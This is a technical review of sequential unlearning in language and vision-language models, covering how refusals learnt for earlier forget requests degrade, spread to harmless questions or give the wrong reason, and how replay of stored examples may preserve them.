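# Preventing catastrophic forgetting of refusal behaviour during sequential unlearning in language models

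## Forget requests, refusals and how their loss is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses one particular part of what it learnt and keeps the rest. Large language models, which generate text by predicting it one fragment at a time, can memorise private details from the web that people may want removed. Publishers object when a model reproduces copyrighted text, and developers may not want a public model to be able to explain how to make a weapon. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the pressure for unlearning to law. European data-protection rules contain a "right to be forgotten". Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, although a court later overturned the decision, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of copyrighted material.

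A demand of this kind is a forget request, and the examples that specify it form its forget set. The retain set holds examples on which the model should answer as it did before. A common way to meet a request is to train the model to refuse, so that it answers "I don't know" to a question about the person concerned instead of giving the facts. In sequential unlearning, also called continual or lifelong unlearning, the developer carries out one request after another on the same model. Training for the tenth request can cause refusal forgetting, the loss of refusals that the model learnt for the first nine.

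### Why developers rarely retrain

The clean way to honour a forget request is to delete the forget set from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Training is partly random, so the same procedure can produce different models. Xu and colleagues call unlearning exact only if it gives the same distribution over models as retraining would. Matching a retrained model's replies on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition.

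Almost nobody can retrain a model for every request. In *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?*, a paper on vision-language models (models that read images as well as text), Jin, Han and Kim (2026) note that retraining takes a lot of computation and that the original training data is often unavailable. Xu and colleagues add a problem that more money would not solve: a fact may have entered the model from records that no one can identify, so there is no definite set to delete. Practical methods therefore adjust the finished model. Testers usually have no retrained model to compare the result with, and this has shaped the measures described below.

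"Forgetting" has two senses in this field. One is the loss of target knowledge, which the requester wants. The other is catastrophic forgetting, an old problem in neural networks in which training on a new task overwrites what the network learnt for an earlier one. Because a model learns refusals through training, catastrophic forgetting during a sequence of requests can erase them and so undo the forgetting that an earlier requester asked for.

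### The standard losses

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make some quantity, the loss, as small as possible. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Ordinary training lowers $\ell = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes the given answer more likely. Most unlearning methods, on the account of Xu and colleagues, lower a sum of the form

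$$J(\theta)=\lambda_f L_f(\theta)+\lambda_r L_r(\theta)+\gamma\,\Omega(\theta,\theta_0).$$

Here $L_f$ is a removal loss on the forget set, $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and $\Omega$ penalises distance from the original parameters $\theta_0$. The coefficients weight the terms, and a method may leave out the last two. The methods differ mainly in $L_f$.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set:

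$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Lowering this loss makes the original answer less likely. The logarithm has no lower bound, so training keeps reducing the answer's probability long after it has become improbable, which damages the model's general ability to write. Two variants try to limit the damage. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set. KL minimisation adds a penalty whenever the model's predictions on the retain set drift from those of the original model. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on invented authors, includes both among its baselines, all of which it describes as weak.

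*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tackles the collapse directly. The method, NPO for short, derives from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. NPO keeps only the answer to avoid:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

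where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the lower bound for the method's greater stability. The gradient shows how it works. Let $r$ be the ratio inside the brackets. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push on each example by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the outset $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1. Once the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, the multiplier with $\beta=0.9$ is about 0.03, so training has almost stopped pressing on that example. The value 0.9 comes from *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), where the limit also appears: as $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

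Refusal training takes another route. It keeps the forget question, swaps the answer for a refusal $y_{\text{idk}}$, and trains in the ordinary way:

$$L_{\text{PO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\right].$$

*TOFU* draws the refusal from a list of 100 phrasings and calls the method preference optimisation (PO). In *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark with text and images, the same name means this kind of loss combined with a DPO term that also penalises the original answer, so two papers that both report PO results may have trained their models differently. *Negative Preference Optimization* has a baseline with the same kind of loss as *TOFU* plus a retain term, labelled IDK+RT.

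Of these methods, only PO and DPO teach a refusal, and DPO does so only when a refusal is the preferred answer. Gradient ascent, its two variants and NPO train the model to stop producing the true answer but don't specify a replacement, so the model may give a different fact, an invention, a string of repeated words or nothing at all. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) lists a further method, Mismatch, which uses randomly constructed text and also teaches no refusal. In the sample replies printed in *CURaTE* (2026), models trained with gradient-based methods produced no output after ten stages, whereas models trained with PO still wrote coherent sentences. However, *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) argues that PO teaches a new response template without eliminating the knowledge stored in the parameters.

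### Adapters and routing

Any of these losses can be used to train all of a model's weights or only an adapter, which is a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The usual design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product $BA$ of two narrow matrices, so the layer computes with $W+BA$ and training changes only $B$ and $A$. Removing the adapter restores the original model. When there are several adapters, a gate or router decides which of them, if any, should handle an input. Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *MLUBench*, a benchmark for multimodal models, train a separate adapter of about 170 megabytes for each task and use a commercial vision-language model as the gate. Jin and colleagues' method, CORE, instead uses a router to blend the outputs of a fixed pool of small modules called refusers.

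### A table of refusals

Refusal forgetting only shows up if someone goes back and tests old requests. Let $R(i,j)$ be the share of request $j$'s forget questions that the model correctly refuses after step $i$ of the sequence. A tester who re-examines every earlier request after every step fills in a triangular table. The numbers in this one are invented:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
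|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 0.95 | | |
| After step 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | |
| After step 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The final average is the mean of the bottom row: (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.767. Mean refusal forgetting compares each earlier request's last score with the score it had just after its own training:

$$F=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left[R(j,j)-R(n,j)\right].$$

For the invented model, this gives (0.35 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.275. The sum excludes the latest request because no step has followed it.

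A developer who tested only the newest request would have seen 0.95 each time and concluded that nothing was wrong. The final average is a better measure but ambiguous, since a model that refused 76.7% of every request's questions from the start, and never lost a refusal, would score the same. Refusal forgetting is also misleading on its own, because a model that never learnt to refuse gets a perfect score of zero. Averaging over time understates the loss too. Jin and colleagues report both "Last", the performance after the final request, and "Avg", the mean over all steps. With requests of equal size, the invented model has step averages of 0.95, 0.875 and 0.767, so its "Avg" is 0.864, almost ten points above its final average.

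Li and colleagues present their results in the same triangular arrangement, with column labels such as A-UB for performance on task A after unlearning task B. Their formal objective differs slightly from $F$ in that it sums, over all tasks, the absolute difference in performance between a model that has unlearned only that task and the model at the end of the sequence, so improvements and declines both count as deviations. They note that the objective measures stability, not whether the underlying method worked.

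### What counts as a correct refusal

Everything in the table depends on how the tester scores each reply. Jin and colleagues want the refusal to fit the request. Their vision-language tests include both image categories that the model must no longer classify and categories of dangerous instructions, and a photograph of a tank can fall under either. If the user asks for the main subject of the picture, the model should decline to classify it. If the user asks how to make the tank, the model should decline because the instructions could hurt someone. A model that answers the classification question with a warning about explosives has given an irrelevant refusal, meaning one whose reason belongs to a different request.

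Jin and colleagues' context-aware refusal rate (CRR) is the share of forget questions that the model refuses in a fitting way. They first write stock refusals for each task. The CLIP text encoder then turns the model's reply and all the stock refusals into vectors, and the reply is assigned to the category of the closest stock refusal. The refusal counts as fitting if the question came from that category. The procedure is repeatable and takes little compute, but it measures closeness of wording. As they describe it, it has no "none of these" outcome, so even a vague refusal is assigned to the nearest category.

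The refusal gap is the share of forget questions that the model refuses in any way, minus the CRR. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 forget questions and refuses the other 90, and 70 of those refusals fit the question. Its CRR is 70% and its refusal gap is 20 percentage points. A wide gap means that the model still refuses, but many of its refusals no longer fit the question.

On the retain set, Jin and colleagues measure the answer rate, the share of questions that the model does not refuse. A low answer rate points to over-refusal, the refusal of questions that no forget request covers. The rate must be compared with the original model's, because that model may already refuse some of these questions. Their unmodified model based on Llama-2 declined about 17% of them. The answer rate also does not measure quality, since a garbled reply counts as an answer. To assess quality, they use three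 text-similarity scores between the replies of the changed and the original model, and a figure they call specificity, which is the changed model's average result on three general benchmarks as a percentage of the original's.

Li and colleagues use GPT-4o to score the replies to forget questions. It receives the subject, the question, the true answer and the reply, and rates the reply 0, 1 or 2. A reply gets 2 if it is sensible and reveals nothing, such as a plain "I don't know", 1 if it leaks part of the answer or has flaws such as repetition, and 0 if it is nonsensical, irrelevant or correct. The final rejection score is the sum of the ratings divided by the highest possible sum, so ratings of 2, 2, 1 and 0 would give 5/8, or 0.625.

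The rejection score gives zero to gibberish as well as to leaked answers because it measures whether the model refuses. Many other measures reward the absence of the true answer. *FIT to Forget* (2026), for example, combines the probability of the reference answer, the overlap in wording with it and the accuracy on individual tokens (the fragments in which a model reads and writes). A stream of repeated syllables resembles the true answer no more than a polite refusal does, so a broken model can look successful on such measures until someone examines the retain set. Li and colleagues state that a hallucinated answer, one that the model made up, also gets a rejection score of zero, even where other measures would rate it highly.

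Because the metric is so strict, a falling score does not distinguish between the old answer coming back and the model no longer making sense, which are very different failures for the person who made the request. The comparison also favours methods that train refusals. None of the four standard methods that Li and colleagues test (gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO) does this, and they themselves attribute the low scores of strong baselines to the metric's strictness. The score can still be used fairly to track one method over time. It does not detect milder kinds of irrelevant refusal, because a non-specific "I can't assist with that" earns full marks whatever the request was about. A model used as judge might also be biased, but when Li and colleagues repeated the scoring for three methods with Gemini and Claude as judges, the gap between their own method and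 the other two persisted.

The same judge scores answers on the retain set for correctness from 0 to 2. A complete refusal scores 0, so over-refusal lowers "model utility". "Forget quality" means the rejection score in *MLUBench*, but in *TOFU* it is based on a statistical comparison with a retrained model. Li and colleagues could not make that comparison because retraining without their well-known entities would have cost too much.

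### What counts as one request

Results from two unlearning sequences can be compared only if the sequences are alike. Xu and colleagues distinguish single requests, batches, and the streams of requests in sequential or continual unlearning. They ask researchers who compare streams to report the units of the requests, their order and overlap, and when testing takes place.

The size of a forget request varies widely between studies. *TOFU* has 200 invented authors with 20 questions each, and its smallest task removes 1% of the data, or two authors. One of Li and colleagues' four tasks removes between 17 and 20 well-known entities. Jin and colleagues run 16 tasks, twelve covering five categories and four covering twenty. Ten requests can therefore remove a few dozen facts or a large part of what a model knows about a field. The kind of material also matters. *FIT to Forget* notes that earlier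 datasets each cover one sort of deletion, mostly in a single round, and introduces PCH, a synthetic benchmark that mixes personal information, copyrighted text and harmful content.

The order of forget requests matters because the interference from a new request may depend on whether the earlier request it resembles is recent or old. Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both reran their sequences in another order for this reason.

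Overlap is the easiest of these to miss. The multimodal experiment in *AIM* (2026) moves from forgetting 5% of the identities in a benchmark to 10% and then 15%. The 10% set contains the whole 5% set, but the second step trains only on the additional identities. A score on the full 10% set therefore mixes old requests with new ones. In the invented table above, that score would be 0.875 after step 2 and would not show that request 1 had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80. The standard 15% set did not contain the 10% set, so *AIM* built its own by moving more identities from the retain pool. Refusing a question about one of those identities counts as over-refusal before the move and as correct after it.

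Few studies publish enough results to fill in the triangular table. Xu and colleagues checked whether well-known evaluations retest earlier targets after later changes. They count ToolDelete, which removes a model's learnt ability to use particular tools, as partial coverage because it reports combined performance after successive batches without tracking the earlier batches separately. They leave the persistence entry empty for MUSE, a benchmark on books and news, because it measures general usefulness across requests but not whether earlier removals held. Full tables may be rare partly because $n$ requests need $n(n+1)/2$ separate tests, which is 6 for three requests and 136 for the sixteen in Jin and colleagues' sequence.

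## What happens to earlier refusals when new requests arrive

Developers cannot always combine removal requests into one large round of training. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks for the removal of her data under European data-protection law, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. The developer has 30 days to meet each request, so it must unlearn Alice's data first and then start from the updated model when Bob's request arrives. The *MUSE* benchmark therefore has a sustainability criterion, which measures how a model's scores change as the number of requests grows.

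Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on text-only models with 7 billion parameters, using the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles as the material to remove. NPO and task vectors (a method that does arithmetic on the model's weights) were especially good at removing memorised text and facts, but they sharply reduced the model's general usefulness and handled successive requests poorly. This early result showed that a sequence of requests degrades a model, but it is not evidence about refusals, because the benchmark's memorisation scores only compare the wording of a reply with the true text.

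Li and colleagues mention O³, a framework by Gao and colleagues for sequential unlearning without a retain set, and Kawakami and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of multimodal models. Two 2026 studies scored refusals throughout a sequence of requests. Both used vision-language models, so their results apply only by analogy to text-only models.

### Two tests on vision-language models

Li and colleagues built MLUBench from 127 well-known entities in nine classes, among them animals, buildings, films and people. They collected 5,105 images and wrote one list of questions for each class, so every film comes with the same five questions, beginning with its title and its director. GPT-4o drafted the answers and the researchers checked them by hand. They kept a question only if two versions of the model LLaVA-v1.6, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, both answered it correctly, because unlearning means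 nothing for a fact that the model never knew. The finished set has 15,414 questions, divided into four tasks:

| Task | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 animals, 5 astronomical bodies | 12 plants |
| B | 12 buildings, 6 companies, 2 cartoons | 12 other cartoons |
| C | 5 films, 15 people | 13 other films |
| D | 15 people, 2 television series | 13 other series |

The model unlearned the tasks in this order, with each step starting from the model produced by the previous one. After each step, the researchers retested every task unlearned so far. They did this with both LLaVA models and, for some methods, with Qwen3-VL-4B.

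All 30 people are in forget sets and none is in a retain set, so the benchmark cannot test whether a model trained to refuse questions about Barack Obama also refuses questions about a politician nobody asked it to forget. The same is true of animals, companies and buildings.

Jin and colleagues use a sequence four times as long to test their method, CORE. Twelve of their 16 tasks come from a safety benchmark that covers six types of harm, such as weapons and violence, with ten categories in each. They split each type into two tasks of five categories. For the other four tasks, they draw 80 categories at random from ImageNet-R, an image classification dataset, and assign 20 to each task. The two kinds of task come in a random order. Every forget example consists of an image, an instruction and the refusal the model should give, which the researchers take from a set that ChatGPT wrote.

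The retain set for classification is good for detecting overly broad refusals. If the model has to forget how to classify tanks, the forget set contains requests to classify pictures of tanks. The retain set contains general questions about the same pictures, as well as requests to classify pictures from categories the model doesn't have to forget. A model that refuses every request about a picture of a tank, or every request to classify something, will therefore do badly on part of the retain set.

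Jin and colleagues ran the test on two systems, one based on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama-2-7B. In each, a connection module converts image features into a form the language model can use. All seven comparison methods train only the connection modules and leave the language model and the image encoder fixed, so any damage they do comes from changes to a small part of the system. Five of the seven update the pretrained connection module itself, which every input passes through. The other two, O³ and MoEAdapter, route inputs to added modules and did better on most measures.

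### Refusal scores that collapse

The table below tracks LLaVA-7B through MLUBench under gradient ascent. The first two rows show the rejection score and utility on Task A. The third shows the model's score on TruthfulQA, a general question-answering benchmark unrelated to the forget requests.

| | After A | After B | After C | After D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection score, Task A | 0.380 | 0.195 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
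| Utility, Task A | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.437 | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The model in the first row was in poor shape from the start of the sequence. It had answered all the plant questions correctly before unlearning, but a single request about animals and planets cut its utility on the plant questions to 0.12. Its rejection score fell by an average of 0.21 across Tasks A, B and C between each task's own training and the end of the sequence, which would look like severe refusal forgetting without this context.

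Much of the later fall probably comes from the model producing gibberish rather than correct answers, though Li and colleagues do not say how many of the zero ratings went to each. After unlearning Task C, the model scored 0.000 on the plant questions and 0.010 on TruthfulQA, so it was unlikely to be giving correct answers about animals. The sample replies also suggest that its language broke down. LLaVA-7B could name the director of a well-known film before unlearning, avoided the question in coherent language after one round of gradient difference, and produced repetitive nonsense after three rounds on other tasks. The score of 0.195 after Task B is harder to interpret because the model could still answer some questions then.

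Gradient ascent also never trained the model to refuse, so the initial 0.380 came from whatever evasions the model produced once it could no longer give the true answer. The first row therefore shows how long this side effect of training lasted.

The size of this by-product varies a great deal. When Li and colleagues put Task C first, gradient ascent's rejection score on it was 0.930 immediately after unlearning, compared with 0.185 when Task C came third. Utility on the films to be retained was only 0.069, so the high score does not mean that the refusals were precise. Three requests later, the rejection score on Task C had dropped to 0.060.

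The decline is consistent across models and benchmarks. Under gradient ascent, the Task A score fell from 0.485 to 0.015 on LLaVA-13B and from 0.450 to zero on Qwen3-VL-4B. Li and colleagues also divided 153 celebrity profiles from another benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, into three tasks, and the score on the first fell from 0.270 to 0.060. Two doctoral students rescored the LLaVA-7B replies by hand and found the same trend on Task A, from 0.450 to zero, so the decline does not depend on using GPT-4o as the judge.

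NPO did worst, although it was designed to avoid collapse. Its Task A score on LLaVA-7B fell from 0.420 to 0.005 after a single further request, and it scored zero on Tasks B, C and D even immediately after training on them. The learning rate may be partly to blame. Li and colleagues chose each method's settings by a search, which gave NPO a rate 17 to 30 times as high as gradient ascent's. This test is therefore weak evidence that NPO is inherently less stable.

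### Refusals that spread

PO does train the model to refuse, and with it the pattern reverses. Li and colleagues use PO to train the adapters in LUMoE, their gated method. To measure the gate's contribution, they removed it and trained one model on all four tasks in turn. The Task A rejection score rose with each new request, from 0.56 to 0.59, 0.69 and 0.70, although the model had no further training on animals or planets. Over the same steps, utility on the plant questions fell from 0.51 to 0.45, 0.37 and 0.27.

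This is an excellent result as measured by refusal forgetting. Tasks B and C also ended slightly higher than they had started, so the average loss is negative, at about −0.07. However, Li and colleagues report that the model was becoming more likely to refuse any question, including those from the retain set, which a developer who looked only at forget sets would miss. The scores on new tasks fit this account, since Task A scored 0.56 immediately after its own training and Task D scored 0.92 immediately after its own. The model had already been through three rounds of refusal training before Task D, so it may have needed little more to refuse the new questions.

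The utility score is zero for both refusals and wrong answers, so wrong answers may account for some of the fall from 0.51 to 0.27. Li and colleagues also trained the ungated model at a learning rate of 0.00004, less than a tenth of the rate they used for the gated adapters. The lower rate may partly explain the ungated model's modest 0.56 on Task A, so the comparison with LUMoE does not isolate the effect of the gate. Neither the scoring method nor the learning rate explains why the rejection score should rise while utility falls.

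The shared question lists may have encouraged refusals to spread. In Task A the model learns to refuse when someone asks for "the common name of this animal", while the retain set contains questions asking for "the common name of this plant". A question the model should refuse therefore differs from one it should answer only in the picture and one word. Real requests might be more varied, and refusals might then spread less.

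### Refusals that give the wrong reason

The CRR and the refusal gap of Jin and colleagues can show whether the model still refuses for the right reason, which the rejection score cannot. The two add up to the share of forget questions that get any refusal. The table shows percentages for the Vicuna-based model after all 16 tasks, for the five methods that update the shared connection module.

| Method | CRR | Refusal gap | Any refusal | Answer rate |
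|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 51.01 | 35.38 | 86.39 | 24.90 |
| LwF | 41.01 | 33.13 | 74.14 | 43.12 |
| GMM | 56.83 | 37.43 | 94.26 | 9.34 |
| EProj | 59.87 | 26.08 | 85.95 | 24.59 |
| SCRUB | 57.69 | 36.95 | 94.64 | 8.84 |

The original model refused about 4% of the forget questions, so the methods clearly taught it to refuse. It kept refusing to the end of the sequence, but 30% to 45% of the refusals, depending on the method, did not fit the question. Of the five methods, SCRUB is an unlearning method, and the other four come from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on successive tasks without losing the earlier ones. One of these four, EWC, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but the penalty did not stop the model from mixing up its reasons for refusing.

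The models also began refusing questions they should have answered, as they did under PO. The original Vicuna-based model answered every question in the retain set. After 16 tasks, the SCRUB model answered fewer than one in eleven, and LwF, the best of the five methods, still refused more than half. The Llama-2-based model fared worse. With the five methods, it refused 92% to 99% of forget questions, and under GMM it answered only 1.3% of the questions it should have answered.

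A model that refuses nearly everything can still have a fairly good CRR. Of the 140 forget categories, 80 (57%) are classification tasks. If each category contributes the same number of questions, and any refusal to classify counts as fitting for any classification task, a model that always replied "I cannot classify this image" would have a CRR of about 57%. GMM, EProj and SCRUB have similar scores. Indiscriminate refusal is only a guess at the reason, but the sample replies in Jin and colleagues' paper give it some support. They show comparison methods refusing harmless questions because they supposedly could not produce a classification or because the content was supposedly violent.

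Jin and colleagues plausibly attribute the low final CRRs to the model forgetting the refusal behaviour it had learnt for earlier tasks, but the totals do not prove this. A refusal that never fitted its question lowers the CRR as much as one that fitted at first and changed later. On the Vicuna-based model, the CRR averaged 14% to 25% over the sequence, which was lower than at the end. Separate scores for each task after each step would show whether earlier refusals had changed or had never fitted.

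### Why later requests interfere with earlier refusals

A little calculus shows how training for one request can affect another. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the loss on an earlier request's refusals, let $g_{\text{old}}$ be its gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest), and let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss for the new request. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, and to a first approximation the old loss changes by

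$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\;g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

If the gradients for the old and new requests point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step strengthens the old refusal, whereas opposing gradients weaken it. The step leaves the old refusal largely unchanged only if the dot product is close to zero, which is hard to arrange when both requests depend on the same weights.

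Most proposed causes start from this sharing. Li and colleagues measured its effect in the simplest case. They used gradient ascent to unlearn only Task A, which covers animals and planets, from Qwen3-VL-4B, then tested the model on the retain sets of all four tasks. Before unlearning, it scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on them. Afterwards, it scored 0.27 on plants, 0.60 on cartoons, 0.68 on films and 0.58 on television series. All four scores fell, and the largest drop was on plants, which are closest to the forgotten material.

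Li and colleagues argue that unlearning is especially difficult in vision-language models because it disturbs the alignment between images and language. They repeated the sequence twice, once updating only the language model and once updating only the vision components. Performance collapsed under gradient ascent in both cases. KL minimisation on the vision components alone did less harm, but the Task A rejection score still fell from 0.475 to 0.150. They also found that the distance between the average image and text representations in Qwen3-VL-4B grew by 5% to 9% after unlearning.

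These experiments show that damaging either half of the system is enough to ruin it, but not that alignment is the main cause or that the problem is unique to models that process images. Repeated gradient ascent damages a language model's ability to generate text whether or not an image encoder is attached, and Lee and colleagues had already seen text-only models deteriorate over successive requests. A text-only control with the same entities and questions would have made the argument much stronger.

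Jin and colleagues put more weight on spurious cues. A model trained on many refusals may learn to refuse in response to a superficial feature of the examples, such as the phrase "main subject of this image" or a dark and smoky picture. If the training data contain only questions to refuse, nothing corrects this mistake. Each new task adds cues, and they begin to overlap. This accounts for both failures in their test. The model refuses harmless questions that contain a cue, and when two tasks share a cue, it gives the later task's reason for refusing the earlier task's questions. In their sample replies, models trained with the comparison methods came to refuse a harmless question whose instruction resembled those in a forget category. The explanation fits the examples well, but the researchers did not confirm it by varying the cues one at a time.

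### Relearning set off by later training

Later training can also bring back the forgotten answer, which is called relearning. This can happen even when the new data do not contain the answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then trained it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage. In another case, training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions.

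Yoon and colleagues found that the topic of new training data affects the return of forgotten material less than the BLUR benchmark had suggested. BLUR supported the usual explanation that data closer to the forgotten subject bring more of it back. But it trained the model for one pass over each dataset, so larger datasets gave it more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the highest score during training, most of the extra recovery from on-topic data disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter.

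They attribute relearning mainly to syntax, that is, to the form of the sentences. To measure similarity of form they count the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another, $d_{\text{Lev}}$, and scale the count by the length of the longer string:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

The main experiment used a text-only Llama-2 model and *TOFU*'s invented authors. The model first unlearned ten authors, and the test was whether it would give their full names again. One set of new training data contained questions about the same authors' birthplaces or occupations, which kept the topic but changed the form. The second set contained questions in the same form as the test, asking for full names, but about different authors. On a scale where identical strings score 1, the average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first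 set and 0.45 for the second.

The set with the same form restored more names under all three unlearning methods tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored nothing even with prolonged training, whereas questions of the same form brought names back within a few updates. The gradients help explain this difference. On the unlearned model, data of the same form produced gradients much closer to those of the forgotten data, so by the approximation above, training on the same-form data also lowered the loss on the forgotten data.

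Yoon and colleagues then looked at which words the model had unlearned in answers such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", which consists of a stock phrase and a name. As unlearning went on, the loss on the stock phrase rose faster than the loss on the name. The model had largely forgotten how to begin the answer but retained more of the name. Training on other authors' names restored the phrase, and the model then produced the forgotten name again.

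If that is right, varied wording in the forget set should help, because suppressing one phrase would no longer be enough. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget questions before unlearning. With 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, no names came back, and the model's average score on the retain set was 0.31 instead of 0.16. They also report that safety-training methods such as DPO, which suppress an answer by teaching a refusal, were far more vulnerable to relearning than the unlearning methods. This suggests that trained refusals are fragile, although the new data in these experiments taught the model to answer questions, which a later forget request normally does not.

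A sequence of forget requests can still contain training of that kind. Gradient difference, for example, trains the model to answer retain questions at every step, and in MLUBench those questions have the same form as the questions it must forget. Retain data for a later request could therefore lead the model to answer questions from an earlier forget request again. This similarity may also explain why the PO model refused more and more questions about animals, since each later task taught it to refuse questions of a similar form. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues tested this directly.

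The clearest case of later deletions reviving earlier ones comes from image generators, which do not refuse requests. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise and can reproduce photographs from their training data. They removed up to 300 photographs of faces from one model, one at a time, and counted how many successfully deleted images later returned, even though the model was not shown them again. With a method called EraseDiff, 12% had returned after 50 requests and 54% after 300. With another method, SISS, the figures were 2% and 8%.

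Strong initial forgetting did not keep deleted photographs from returning. In the run of 300 deletions, EraseDiff's outputs resembled the deleted photographs least immediately after each deletion, yet it had the highest rate of return. Kim and colleagues predicted returns better by searching for a slightly altered version of each photograph from which the model could remove noise more easily. The greater the improvement over the original, the more likely the original was to return during the next 30 deletions. They therefore changed each deletion to target the nearby version that the model could most easily restore instead of the exact photograph, which is somewhat like paraphrasing the forget set. With this change to SISS, 3% of the deleted images had returned after 300 requests.

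## Rehearsing earlier refusals with stored examples

The model learnt its refusals from examples, so supporters of replay argue that it can keep them by training on some of those examples again. The developer mixes a small stock of examples from earlier tasks, called the buffer, into the training data for each new task. In sequential unlearning, the buffer would hold questions from earlier forget requests, each with the refusal the model should give. *ICCU* (2026), which describes a method based on refusal rules, states that under any such remedy a new request should neither undo earlier unlearning nor reduce general ability, and the order of the requests should make no difference.

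### One training step with replay

Suppose a developer has carried out requests 1 and 2 and is now working on request 3. Let $D_3$ be the new forget set, $D_r$ the retain set and $B$ the buffer of questions and refusals from requests 1 and 2. Adding replay to refusal training gives the loss

$$\begin{aligned}L(\theta)=&-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_{\text{idk}})\in D_3}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\right]\\&-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_{\text{idk}})\in B}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\right]\\&-\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].\end{aligned}$$

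The first line trains the model on the new refusals, the second rehearses the stored ones, and the third trains the model to keep answering retain questions. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\lambda_r$ weight the second and third lines.

For one training step, the developer draws a small batch, such as eight questions from request 3, four from the buffer and four from the retain set. The model assigns a probability to the desired reply to each question, and the training program updates the model to lower the combined loss. If the model still gives a stored refusal with probability 0.99, the loss on that example is only 0.01. If the probability has fallen to 0.2, the loss is 1.6, so the refusals the model has forgotten most have the most influence on the update.

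The approximation used earlier for the effect of a new request now has three parts:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\left(g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}+\beta\,\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2+\lambda_r\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{ret}}\right),$$

where $g_{\text{ret}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the retain set. The middle part is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and rehearsal always pushes the old loss down. Suppose that $g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$ is −0.6 and $g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{ret}}$ is −0.2, with $\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$ and both coefficients equal to 1. Without replay, the old loss would rise by $0.8\eta$. With replay, it falls by $0.2\eta$.

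This calculation assumes that the buffer represents the earlier requests well. A buffer of 500 examples shared among the 140 forget categories in Jin and colleagues' sequence would hold only three or four examples of each.

### Dark experience replay

The text of a stored refusal specifies only which word fragment should come next at each point. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, proposed storing the model's output scores as well. These scores, or logits, are the numbers that a model computes for every possible output before it turns them into probabilities. Dark experience replay penalises the model when its current scores $f_\theta(x)$ drift from the stored scores $z$:

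$$L_{\text{DER}}=L_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\in B}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\right].$$

The scores contain more information than the text because they show which other replies the model was likely to give. In a sequence of forget requests, the developer would have to record the scores after the refusal training for each request, because the original model's scores would favour the answer that the requester wanted removed.

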